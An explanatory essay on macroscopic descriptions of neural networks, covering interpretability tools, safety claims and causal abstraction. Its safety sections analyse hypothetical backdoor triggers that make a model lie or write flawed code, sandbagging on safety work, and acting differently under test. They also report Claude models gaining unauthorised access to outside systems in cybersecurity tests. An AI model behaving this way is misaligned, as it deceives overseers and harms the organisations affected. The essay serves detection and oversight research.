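# Macroscopic descriptions of neural networks: structure above neurons, features and circuits

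## What a macroscopic description of a neural network would be

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. The people who train a network usually cannot say how it arrives at its answers, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

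Most of this work is microscopic. Researchers look for the smallest meaningful parts of a network, trace how those parts connect, and explain the network in those terms. A macroscopic description would use far fewer parts or variables, each at a larger scale, and would still predict what the network does. Other sciences describe the same object at both scales. Biologists describe a body in terms of cells and organs, and physicists describe a gas in terms of its molecules or its temperature and pressure. Since about 2020, interpretability researchers have been asking whether neural networks can also be described at both scales.

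### The small parts

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, for example, consists of layers of neurons, as most networks do. A neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The number it passes on is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

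*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It becomes active when earlier neurons detect windows in the upper part of an image patch and wheels in the lower part. "Wheel", "window" and "car" are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. A direction may coincide with a single neuron, as it does here, or combine many. These features and the weights that connect them make up a circuit. Anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing one of its weights, which makes claims about circuits easy to test.

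In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell which of the two caused the activity. It also works because a space of *n* dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, though only *n* that are exactly so. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them are active at once. However, superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

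Superposition seems to be worse in language models. Most of these are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. When a transformer processes a sentence about a car, no single number in the vector needs to mean "car".

The usual tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from that list:

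**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + f_F**d**_F

Here **b** is a fixed offset, each **d** is a learned direction of length one, and each f measures how strongly the feature is present. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's. The penalty favours reconstructions that use few features. The set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary, and ideally one entry will be active for cars and little else. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

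A linear probe is a simpler tool that looks for a single concept chosen in advance. The researcher collects examples with and without the concept and looks for a weighted sum of activations that tells them apart. Probes take little compute, but they detect only correlation. A probe for cars could do well in the layer just before the car neuron, where the network has detected only wheels and windows, because wheels and windows together predict cars.

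Researchers test whether a direction affects a network's behavior by intervening on it. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations, such as adding the car direction while the network processes an image of an empty street. Ablation means removing a direction or a component to see what the network can no longer do. Templeton and colleagues did both in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to produce text identifying itself as the bridge. When they gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off the active features one at a time, the features for the wish to be alone and for sadness had the most effect on how likely the model was to continue with "sad" rather than "happy".

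The names of such features are approximate, so even at the smallest scale a short label leaves out detail. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, and weaker activations are less specific. The bridge feature also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

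### Where the question came from

Interest in larger structure is about as old as the study of circuits. In 2020, Olah and colleagues presented their method as a way of zooming in and compared it with the microscopes that first showed biologists cells. They acknowledged that rigorous statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about what a whole model does. They hoped that, with enough effort, statements about behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits.

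They had also noticed that the same abstract patterns, or motifs, recurred in different circuits. In one motif, the network detects two cases separately and then merges them. InceptionV1 recognises left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, and then has neurons that respond to both. The researchers suggested that such motifs might in the long run matter more than individual circuits.

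A year later, in *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks have large structures comparable to organs or brain regions. They likened interpretability to anatomy and wrote that most of the work so far had looked at tiny veins, whereas biological anatomy mostly studies larger structures such as the heart or the respiratory system.

Olah (2023) drew these remarks together in *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay he called extremely speculative. His main hope is that features have an organisation of their own. Many features in vision models come in families, such as a set of curve detectors that differ only in the angle of the curve. Olah compared this to a database, which can be understood despite having an enormous number of entries because it has a structure. He saw hints of the same thing in language models, some of which have neurons for "token X in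 language Y", a family with two variables. But superposition hides most such structure. A network loses least by packing together unrelated features, like cars and dogs, so its neurons are a poor guide to how the features are organised.

The same essay describes how the two scales could support each other. A macroscopic theory can start without a microscopic one, as biologists studied heredity long before anyone knew about DNA. But the microscopic theory can show where the macroscopic one will fail. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting the condensation requires a theory of molecules. Olah still wanted research to begin with the small parts, because he thought it was too easy to find illusory support for a large-scale hypothesis.

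### Four meanings of "macroscopic"

These writers use biological and physical comparisons almost interchangeably, but organs and gas laws are different in kind. "Macroscopic" can refer to at least four things in a neural network.

A macroscopic description can refer to larger parts, such as regions or modules, that group many features and circuits. In one layer of InceptionV1, which the designers had split into parallel branches, Voss and colleagues found all 30 curve-related features in a single branch holding 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Researchers have to discover such parts, because the units that engineers build do not necessarily match them. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, often have several unrelated functions, and that whole layers are too coarse to match a network's natural divisions.

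A macroscopic description can also use summary variables, which are single numbers that describe a trait of the whole model, as temperature describes the motion of many molecules. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that seems to track how far Claude 3 Sonnet is playing the role of an AI assistant. When they set it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model "Who are you?", it said it was a person.

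A third meaning is functional organisation: how information moves and which processes can use it. For example, the study accompanying Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found that language models hold a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts they are reasoning with, much as a person has conscious access to only some of what the brain is doing.

Finally, laws of training and scale describe how networks change as they learn or grow. A model's loss, which measures its prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power, except for a visible bump. Olah attributes this bump to the formation of induction heads, circuits that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

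A network could have some of these without the others, so evidence for one sort of macroscopic description is weak evidence for the rest. A trait could be a single number that influences the whole network without belonging to any region of it, just as temperature has no location in a gas. A model could have neat regions even if its behavior can't be summarized briefly. Scaling laws can accurately predict the average error of models that nobody has built yet without predicting how any one of them will respond to a particular question.

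### Why size forces the question

A list of features and circuits might be enough to describe a small network, but in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, the features alone number in the millions. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the residual stream halfway through the model. About 65% of the entries in the largest were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. That left around 12 million live features, or 13 million by Olah's later count.

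At any given token, fewer than 300 of these features were active, so a person could read through them and get an idea of what the model was representing at that moment. But reading the whole dictionary of 13 million features would take about a century at one minute per feature and forty hours a week. The dictionary also covers only one point in the middle of one model and doesn't describe how the features connect.

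The dictionary was also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah roughly estimated how many features were missing. The dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He reasoned that if each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places, the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, which would put the total above a billion. Olah called the missing features a kind of dark matter that perhaps makes up most of the network's features, each too rare for current methods to pick out.

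Templeton and colleagues found separate evidence for this when they checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature of their own. The result depended on how often the word appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance. The researchers thought that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study of how to train larger dictionaries, starts from the similar premise that language models learn many concepts, so an autoencoder has to be very large to recover all the relevant ones.

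These estimates assume that each concept has its own feature, which is doubtful. A model might represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". The dictionary could then lack a New York City feature without missing anything. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A network may not have a definite number of features, and Templeton and colleagues wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. But this uncertainty hardly helps anyone who wants a complete list. If features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, researchers are already choosing a level of detail, and they need a reason for their choice.

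One way to cope with the numbers would be to have other AI systems do the reading. Olah thought in 2023 that this might be necessary, but he worried that people would have to trust the auditing model, and that the result might resemble the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which establishes the answer without letting a human follow it. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, had made a related argument about brains. They argued that even a perfect model of a neural circuit, down to the ion channels, would not amount to understanding if running it were the only way to predict behaviour. They wanted simple, coarse-grained models, ideally a hierarchy of them at different levels of detail, because moving between the levels shows which details matter for a given behaviour.

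### The five hurdles

In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem, followed by understanding very large models. Sparse autoencoders had since made progress on superposition. He now imagined a path that began with extracting features, continued with understanding the circuits that connect them, and ended with turning this microscopic understanding into a macroscopic picture. He expected five hurdles along the way.

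One difficulty is missing features, or dark matter. Another is cross-layer superposition. It makes little difference in training whether a feature sits in the seventeenth layer or the eighteenth, so a network may spread it across several. Templeton and colleagues partly avoided this by studying the residual stream, which adds up the output of all earlier layers, but their method still misses whatever later layers contribute to a feature. Attention superposition is the same difficulty in attention heads. A single way of moving information between tokens may be spread over many heads, each of which also helps carry out other such operations.

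The fourth hurdle is interference weights, which arise because features share neurons. In InceptionV1, the car feature uses neurons that mostly detect dogs. Any later neuron that uses them to recognise dogs also receives some of the car signal, so the weights appear to connect cars to dogs, although this connection does nothing useful. With millions of features, such false connections could obscure the real ones. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking only which features influenced the output on a single prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to see these weights as a central obstacle to understanding the model beyond single prompts.

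Olah's fifth hurdle is zooming out, or getting from many correct small facts to an account of the whole. Two months earlier, Templeton and colleagues had described the same difficulty. They wrote that the sheer number of features and circuits would remain a challenge even if every other problem disappeared, and suggested that larger-scale structure might help. Olah did not think the hurdles had to be overcome in order. Superposition had held up nearly everything that came after it, but these five hurdles block one another less, so researchers could start looking for a macroscopic description while most features were still undiscovered.

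## Why the questions that matter for safety may be macroscopic

The size of language models is one reason to look for a macroscopic description, and the kind of question people ask about them is another. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah gave "a model will never lie" and "a model will never manipulate us" as examples of claims that safety researchers would like to be able to make. Neither claim is stated in terms of neurons, features or circuits, so it isn't obvious how knowledge of these would establish it.

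### The argument

The case for thinking that such claims need a macroscopic description has four premises:

1. Safety claims cover every input a model could receive, including inputs nobody has tried.
2. They use words such as "lie", "goal" and "intend", which don't name any single neuron, feature or circuit.
3. A complete list of a model's parts would not include definitions of these words. Anyone who had the list would still need a rule for telling which arrangements of parts amount to a lie.
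4. Any rule short enough to use will refer to larger-scale variables, such as what the model takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about.

If all four are true, nobody can answer these safety questions without some macroscopic description.

The first premise concerns how safety differs from most of machine learning, which deals with average performance on a known range of inputs. Olah pointed out that safety researchers worry about the worst case and about inputs unlike any in training. He thought the task might be slightly easier because perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, but found it very unclear how to define those.

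The word "lie" describes how a model's information, output and purpose relate to one another, rather than a part of the model. Suppose a model writes that a bridge is safe when the bridge is about to collapse. This is a lie if the model has information that the bridge is unsafe and is trying to make the reader believe otherwise. It is a mistake if the model's information is out of date, and neither if the model is writing dialogue for a novel. The output could be the same in all three cases, and so could many of the active features.

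The third premise is that we can't tell from a model's parts whether it is lying unless we know how lying relates to those parts. The parts determine whether the model lies, just as the motions of molecules determine the temperature of a gas. But nobody could calculate the temperature from a list of those motions without knowing that it depends on the molecules' average kinetic energy.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A lie about a bridge and a lie about a tax return draw on different knowledge, so a list of the circuits involved in lying might never end. A usable rule would have to identify what those circuits have in common. But they may have nothing in common, because people may use the word "lying" for many unrelated behaviors in a model. In that case, no short macroscopic description of the model's lying would be true.

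### Replacing inputs with features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of superposition in small networks, includes a proposal for dealing with the first premise. Nobody can check every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different inputs of only 100 tokens each. But a trained network has a fixed set of features, so researchers with a complete list could check the features instead. They would replace a claim about inputs,

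for every input *x*, the model does not lie on *x*,

with a claim about the circuits that the network's features form,

for every circuit *C* built from the features in *F*, *C* is not a lying circuit.

The researchers called this a significant step towards showing that certain types of circuits don't exist. They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns" (dangers nobody has thought to test for), because a full list of features would in a sense cover everything the network does.

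The claim about circuits implies the claim about inputs only under certain assumptions:

- *F* is complete. It includes every feature that can affect the output on any input, however rarely the feature is active.
- Every lie comes from a circuit built from features in *F*. None comes from interference between features that share neurons, or from information that the network stores in some other form.
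- Researchers can recognise a lying circuit from its features and weights, without running the model on every input.

Under these assumptions, any lie the model told would be produced by a circuit built from *F*, and researchers would recognise that circuit when they checked it. So if they have checked every circuit and found none that produces lies, the model never lies. In practice they would also need a fast way to search, because the 12 million or so live features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 72 trillion pairs, and a circuit can contain far more than two features.

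It is hard to establish that a list of features is complete. In a network without superposition, each neuron would be a feature, so researchers could count the neurons. When they use sparse autoencoders to extract features from an ordinary network after training, they have no easy way of knowing how many there should be. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses its own authors as an example of how rare a feature can be. Language models contain information about some of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens of text. The researchers also warned against settling for a list that works only on a narrow range of inputs. Features that are active together often have directions at right angles to one another, which makes a model easier to understand on one kind of text. A safety claim, however, has to hold for all kinds.

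To recognise a lying circuit, researchers would again have to define lying. A model that can write a novel about a con man, or warn someone about a scam, presumably has features and circuits that represent deception. Finding them would not show that the model deceives its users. Researchers would also need to know when the model uses these circuits and for what purpose. Listing the features could therefore help them check the "never" in a claim that a model never lies, but they would still need to define what counts as a lie.

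### The rare mechanism

A macroscopic description could also miss the cause of dangerous behaviour. That behaviour may depend on one small mechanism that the model almost never uses, and any average will hide that mechanism.

Suppose a model answers honestly unless an input contains a certain trigger, in which case it always lies. If 1 input in 10 million contains the trigger, the model's honesty score, the share of inputs it answers honestly, is 0.9999999 instead of 1. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and needs about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if a service ran the model on a billion inputs a day, the model would lie about 100 times a day. An attacker who knew the trigger could make the model lie every time.

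Averaging the model's internal activity has the same problem. If a variable for deception normally has a standard deviation of 1 and the trigger raises it by 10, its average over all inputs rises by only 0.000001. Researchers would have to average over about four trillion inputs for that rise to be twice the standard error.

Real incidents can look this rare, depending on how people count them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. However, all four occurred in cybersecurity tests from one supplier. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the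 real internet. Anthropic had found three of the cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have gone online, a rate of one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because they average over different situations, and neither measures how likely Claude is to behave this way in general.

Microscopic methods can also miss a rare mechanism. If each input in the example has 1,000 tokens and one of them is the trigger, the trigger makes up one in 10 billion tokens. If it were equally rare in the training data, it would be hundreds of times too rare to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature in the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A complete list of features would include the trigger, but nobody has such a list.

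A macroscopic variable doesn't have to be an average over inputs. Researchers could measure the deception variable separately on each input, where a jump of ten standard deviations would be obvious. This would work if the trigger acted through that variable, for example by switching the model to a dishonest persona. It would fail if the trigger led straight to one harmful output and left the variable unchanged. Even when it worked, it would catch the lie only as it happened, without revealing in advance that the trigger existed.

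### Sorting the questions

Some safety questions are macroscopic because they concern a tendency that affects much of what a model does, while others concern one mechanism or piece of knowledge.

| Question | Likely scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model hold back effort when it works on safety research? | Macroscopic | The loss is spread over many tasks, and each weak result could be an ordinary failure. |
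| Does it pursue the same unintended goal in different kinds of work? | Macroscopic | A goal is something that many different actions have in common. |
| Does a secret phrase make it write code with a hidden weakness? | Microscopic | The mechanism may be tiny and inactive on almost all inputs. |
| Has it memorised the recipe for a particular poison? | Microscopic | Its general character gives little information about a single fact. |
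| Does it behave differently when it takes a situation to be a test? | Both | One variable may represent "this is a test", but many small clues could set it off. |
| Will it never lie? | Both | "Lie" needs a large-scale definition, and "never" needs a search for rare exceptions. |

This sorting is provisional because it depends on how models turn out to work. For example, if a secret phrase worked by changing the model's whole character, a macroscopic method might find it.

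### Misalignment in a single computation

The questions about withheld effort and weakened code correspond to two of the eight threats that Anthropic considers in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). In the February edition, Anthropic called this part "Sabotage", a type of action. In August it changed the title to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and included a section of definitions.

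In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular context. To count as misaligned, a computation must meet two conditions. First, a reasonable person who fully understood the situation, perhaps with interpretability tools that don't exist yet, would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Second, the computation influences the output, or plausibly could. Nobody has to be able to observe the computation, so scheming within a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers) counts as misaligned even when the resulting text looks harmless.

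Under this definition, a single computation is enough for misalignment, so a rare mechanism counts even if an average would hide it. But a person has to judge whether the computation is misaligned, and will think in terms of purposes and deception, not weights. As with the list of features, someone still has to connect the small-scale computation to those large-scale concepts.

Anthropic accounts for scale with additional terms, which Mowshowitz paraphrases. Misalignment is coherent if it serves some goal or set of preferences that people would reject. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad enough range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it occurs under conditions narrow enough for developers to miss it. Anthropic considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It also expects context-dependent misalignment to cause little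 harm, but is less confident about this. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Mowshowitz likes the definition but doubts that the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is in the right place. A model that behaves badly only when it is confident it isn't in training or being tested might do so throughout its real use and still count as context-dependent. He also thinks the definition should require that a reasonable person would find the computation unjustified on reflection, since there can be good reasons to break a rule. The definition leaves out honest mistakes too, and he cites Nate Soares's point that an AI could cause harm just by carelessly setting up other AI agents.

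### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and looked only at outcomes. They wanted to know whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they behave inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all tasks *i*:

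error-incoherence = Σᵢ varianceᵢ / Σᵢ errorᵢ

A score of 0 means that the model always makes the same mistakes, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

Their coding tasks give the simplest version. Suppose a model's code fails a certain test in a fraction *p* of its attempts. The error is then *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Code that fails in all 30 of 30 attempts scores 0, and code that fails in three of 30 scores 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used probabilities instead:

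error = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)]

Here y is the right answer, f is the model's distribution over answers in one attempt, f̄ is a kind of average of those distributions, E is the average over attempts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions, 500 software problems and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each task. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three random samples for each set.

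Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each question by median length, the longer half had substantially more incoherent errors but similar average accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts generally made errors less incoherent because it reduced the variance without changing the bias.

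Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The team concluded that these models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

They predicted from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and be less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If so, looking for a hidden goal inside a model may be the wrong way to understand many of its failures, because no stable goal produced them. That would count against the fourth premise of the argument, at least for the word "goal".

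The prediction goes well beyond the evidence. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the study switches between its technical meaning of "incoherence" and the everyday one, and that its conclusions about future alignment don't follow from its experiments. The researchers noted that their tasks had well-specified objectives. When developers train a model on the wrong objective, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because such models would learn the wrong objective well.

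A reliable mechanism can also look random under this measure. Suppose the trigger from the earlier example is in one of the ten sets of worked examples, and makes the model's code fail a test it otherwise passes. The model fails in three of 30 attempts and gets an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though the trigger works every time. By Anthropic's definition, those three computations could be misaligned however rarely the trigger appeared, but applying that definition would first require finding the mechanism and understanding what it was for.

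## Theory: when a higher-level description is true of a network

Any numerical function of a network's activations can be treated as a large-scale variable. A researcher could add up the activations in one layer and call the total "honesty". Most such variables would be useless, so a theory of macroscopic description has to specify what makes a variable part of a true account of the network. The main attempts use mathematics from the study of causation and from physics.

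### Summaries that follow their own law

Suppose h is the full state of a network at one step, F is the rule that produces the next state (one layer of the network, for instance), and φ is a summary that turns a full state into a few numbers. The summary follows its own law if there is a rule G such that, for every state h,

φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h))

The left-hand side is the summary of the network's state after it takes a step. The right-hand side is the result of applying the simpler rule to the summary of its current state. If the two always agree, someone who knows only the current summary can predict the next one. Replacing many variables with a few is called coarse-graining, so this is the coarse-graining condition.

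Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose their activations change from one step to the next like this:

h₁′ = 0.5h₁ + 0.3h₂
h₂′ = 0.1h₁ + 0.3h₂

One summary is the sum of the two activations, s = h₁ + h₂. Adding the two equations gives s′ = 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ = 0.6s. If the activations start at (10, 0), they become (5, 1), and if they start at (0, 10), they become (3, 3). The individual activations differ, but their sum goes from 10 to 6 in both cases.

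If the last weight changes from 0.3 to 0.5, the next sum becomes s′ = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a sum of 10, but they lead to sums of 6 and 8, so no rule that uses only the current sum can predict both results. In general, the condition fails whenever two states with the same summary lead to states with different summaries.

The network with the changed weight still has a summary that follows its own law, though a less obvious one. The quantity h₁ + √3h₂ shrinks to about 67% of its value at every step, whatever the two activations are. The sum s = h₁ + h₂ can also serve as an approximation. If neither activation is negative, the next sum is between 0.6s and 0.8s, so the rule s′ = 0.7s is off by at most 0.1s in a single step. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the purpose and the number of steps to be predicted.

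Trivial summaries also satisfy this condition, such as one that assigns 0 to every state or one that keeps every activation. A useful summary has far fewer variables than the network but still determines the behaviour that people care about. For a claim about lying, it would need enough information to tell a lie from a mistake.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the same condition to explanations of networks. They start with a simple algorithm and a mapping that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the algorithm.

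### Explaining a part or summarising the whole

There are two ways to simplify a network: summarise it, or explain one part completely and leave out the rest. The post *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* compares explaining one part to taking a subset in mathematics, which keeps some elements of a set and drops the others. It compares summarising to taking a quotient, which keeps every element but treats certain ones as the same, as the sum s does with all pairs of activations that have the same total.

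A subset is like one chapter of a book, which has every word of that part but leaves out the rest of the story. A quotient is like a plot summary, which covers the whole story roughly, without the exact wording.

Explaining part of a network tends to give exact predictions on a narrow range of inputs. For example, researchers have found the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to work out who receives the object in sentences where one person gives something to another. This circuit explains very little about other sentences. Other descriptions summarize the whole network, such as the idea that image classifiers detect curves in early layers and combine them into more complicated shapes in later ones. This summary applies to every image but predicts only general properties of what the network will do. The two approaches become the same when the part being explained is the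 whole network, as in a small network whose algorithm for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) researchers have worked out almost completely.

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* classes most interpretability research as work on subsets and argues for combining it with work on quotients. A summary of the network could direct researchers to the parts most worth studying, such as a module that reasons about human psychology. They could then test the summary by studying single neurons in detail. One reader suggested in a comment on the post that a high-level model is itself a kind of subset, because it is valid only for some inputs.

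Neither an exact account of one circuit nor a summary is enough to establish a claim such as "the model never lies", because the account doesn't cover inputs that use other circuits and the summary can leave out a rare trigger for lying.

### Testing a description by intervening

A simple description can satisfy the coarse-graining condition while a network runs normally and still misrepresent how the network works. Linear probes have the same weakness because they detect only correlation. Causal abstraction is stricter because it requires the description to stay correct when someone interferes with the network.

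In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might do this by adding x and y first and then adding z. To find out whether the network does the same, the researchers look for a location, meaning some group of neurons, that holds x + y. They test a candidate location with an interchange intervention:

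1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the candidate location. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With x + y set to 9 and z still 3, it gives 12, so the network should give 12 as well.

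Wrong answers can be informative too. An output of 6 would suggest that the location has no effect on the result, while 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers, not just the first two.

One correct answer could be a coincidence, so the researchers would repeat the test with other inputs. For single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, both in this test and in the corresponding test for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

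The general definition adds interventions to the coarse-graining condition. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω can translate. In the standard version, constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables also has its own block of the network's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes explicit in its formal definition that these blocks can't overlap but may leave out some of the network's variables.

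Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm:

accuracy = (interventions with matching outputs) / (interventions tried)

If the adding network gave the predicted sum after 970 of 1,000 interchanges, it would score 0.97. The score measures how often the network responds to interference as the algorithm does, which is separate from its accuracy on the task.

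Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", which made the task hard. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and a simpler one got 46%. The researchers compared both with an algorithm that matches up the corresponding phrases of the two sentences and combines the results. They found part of this algorithm's structure in the BERT network but not in the simpler one.

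Superposition makes variables harder to locate, because a variable may be spread over neurons that also help represent other things. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such cases by allowing researchers to redescribe the network with new variables before grouping them into blocks. For example, a researcher could rotate the axes for two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures h₁ + h₂ and the other h₁ − h₂. The researcher could then change the sum without changing the difference, even though no single neuron holds either.

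Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that held the two intermediate results, but after rotating the activation space they found directions that did. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts the rotation until interchange interventions give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

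### Marr's three levels

Geiger and colleagues connect this kind of explanation to the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who argued in 1982 that people can study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the adding network, the problem would be summing three numbers, the algorithm would be adding x and y before z, and the implementation would be the neurons and weights.

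Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network, so they have full access to the implementation level, and they can observe what the network does by giving it inputs. They usually lack the level in between, which describes the algorithm the network uses. An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm by tying its steps to particular activations.

Marr's levels differ from scale. An account of how a single circuit repeats patterns from earlier in the text is algorithmic, yet it covers a tiny part of a language model. There can also be several algorithmic descriptions of differing specificity. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example of gradient descent, a general method for training networks. Adam is a more specific version, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still.

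In the earlier example of the unsafe bridge, the difference between a lie and a mistake is at the algorithmic level, because it depends on whether the model used its information about the bridge to decide what to write.

### Too many descriptions pass the test

In 2025, two groups showed that a perfect score on these tests can be much weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when researchers may redescribe each layer with any invertible function, however complicated, and not only a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

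- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, so they could be put in a numbered list.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
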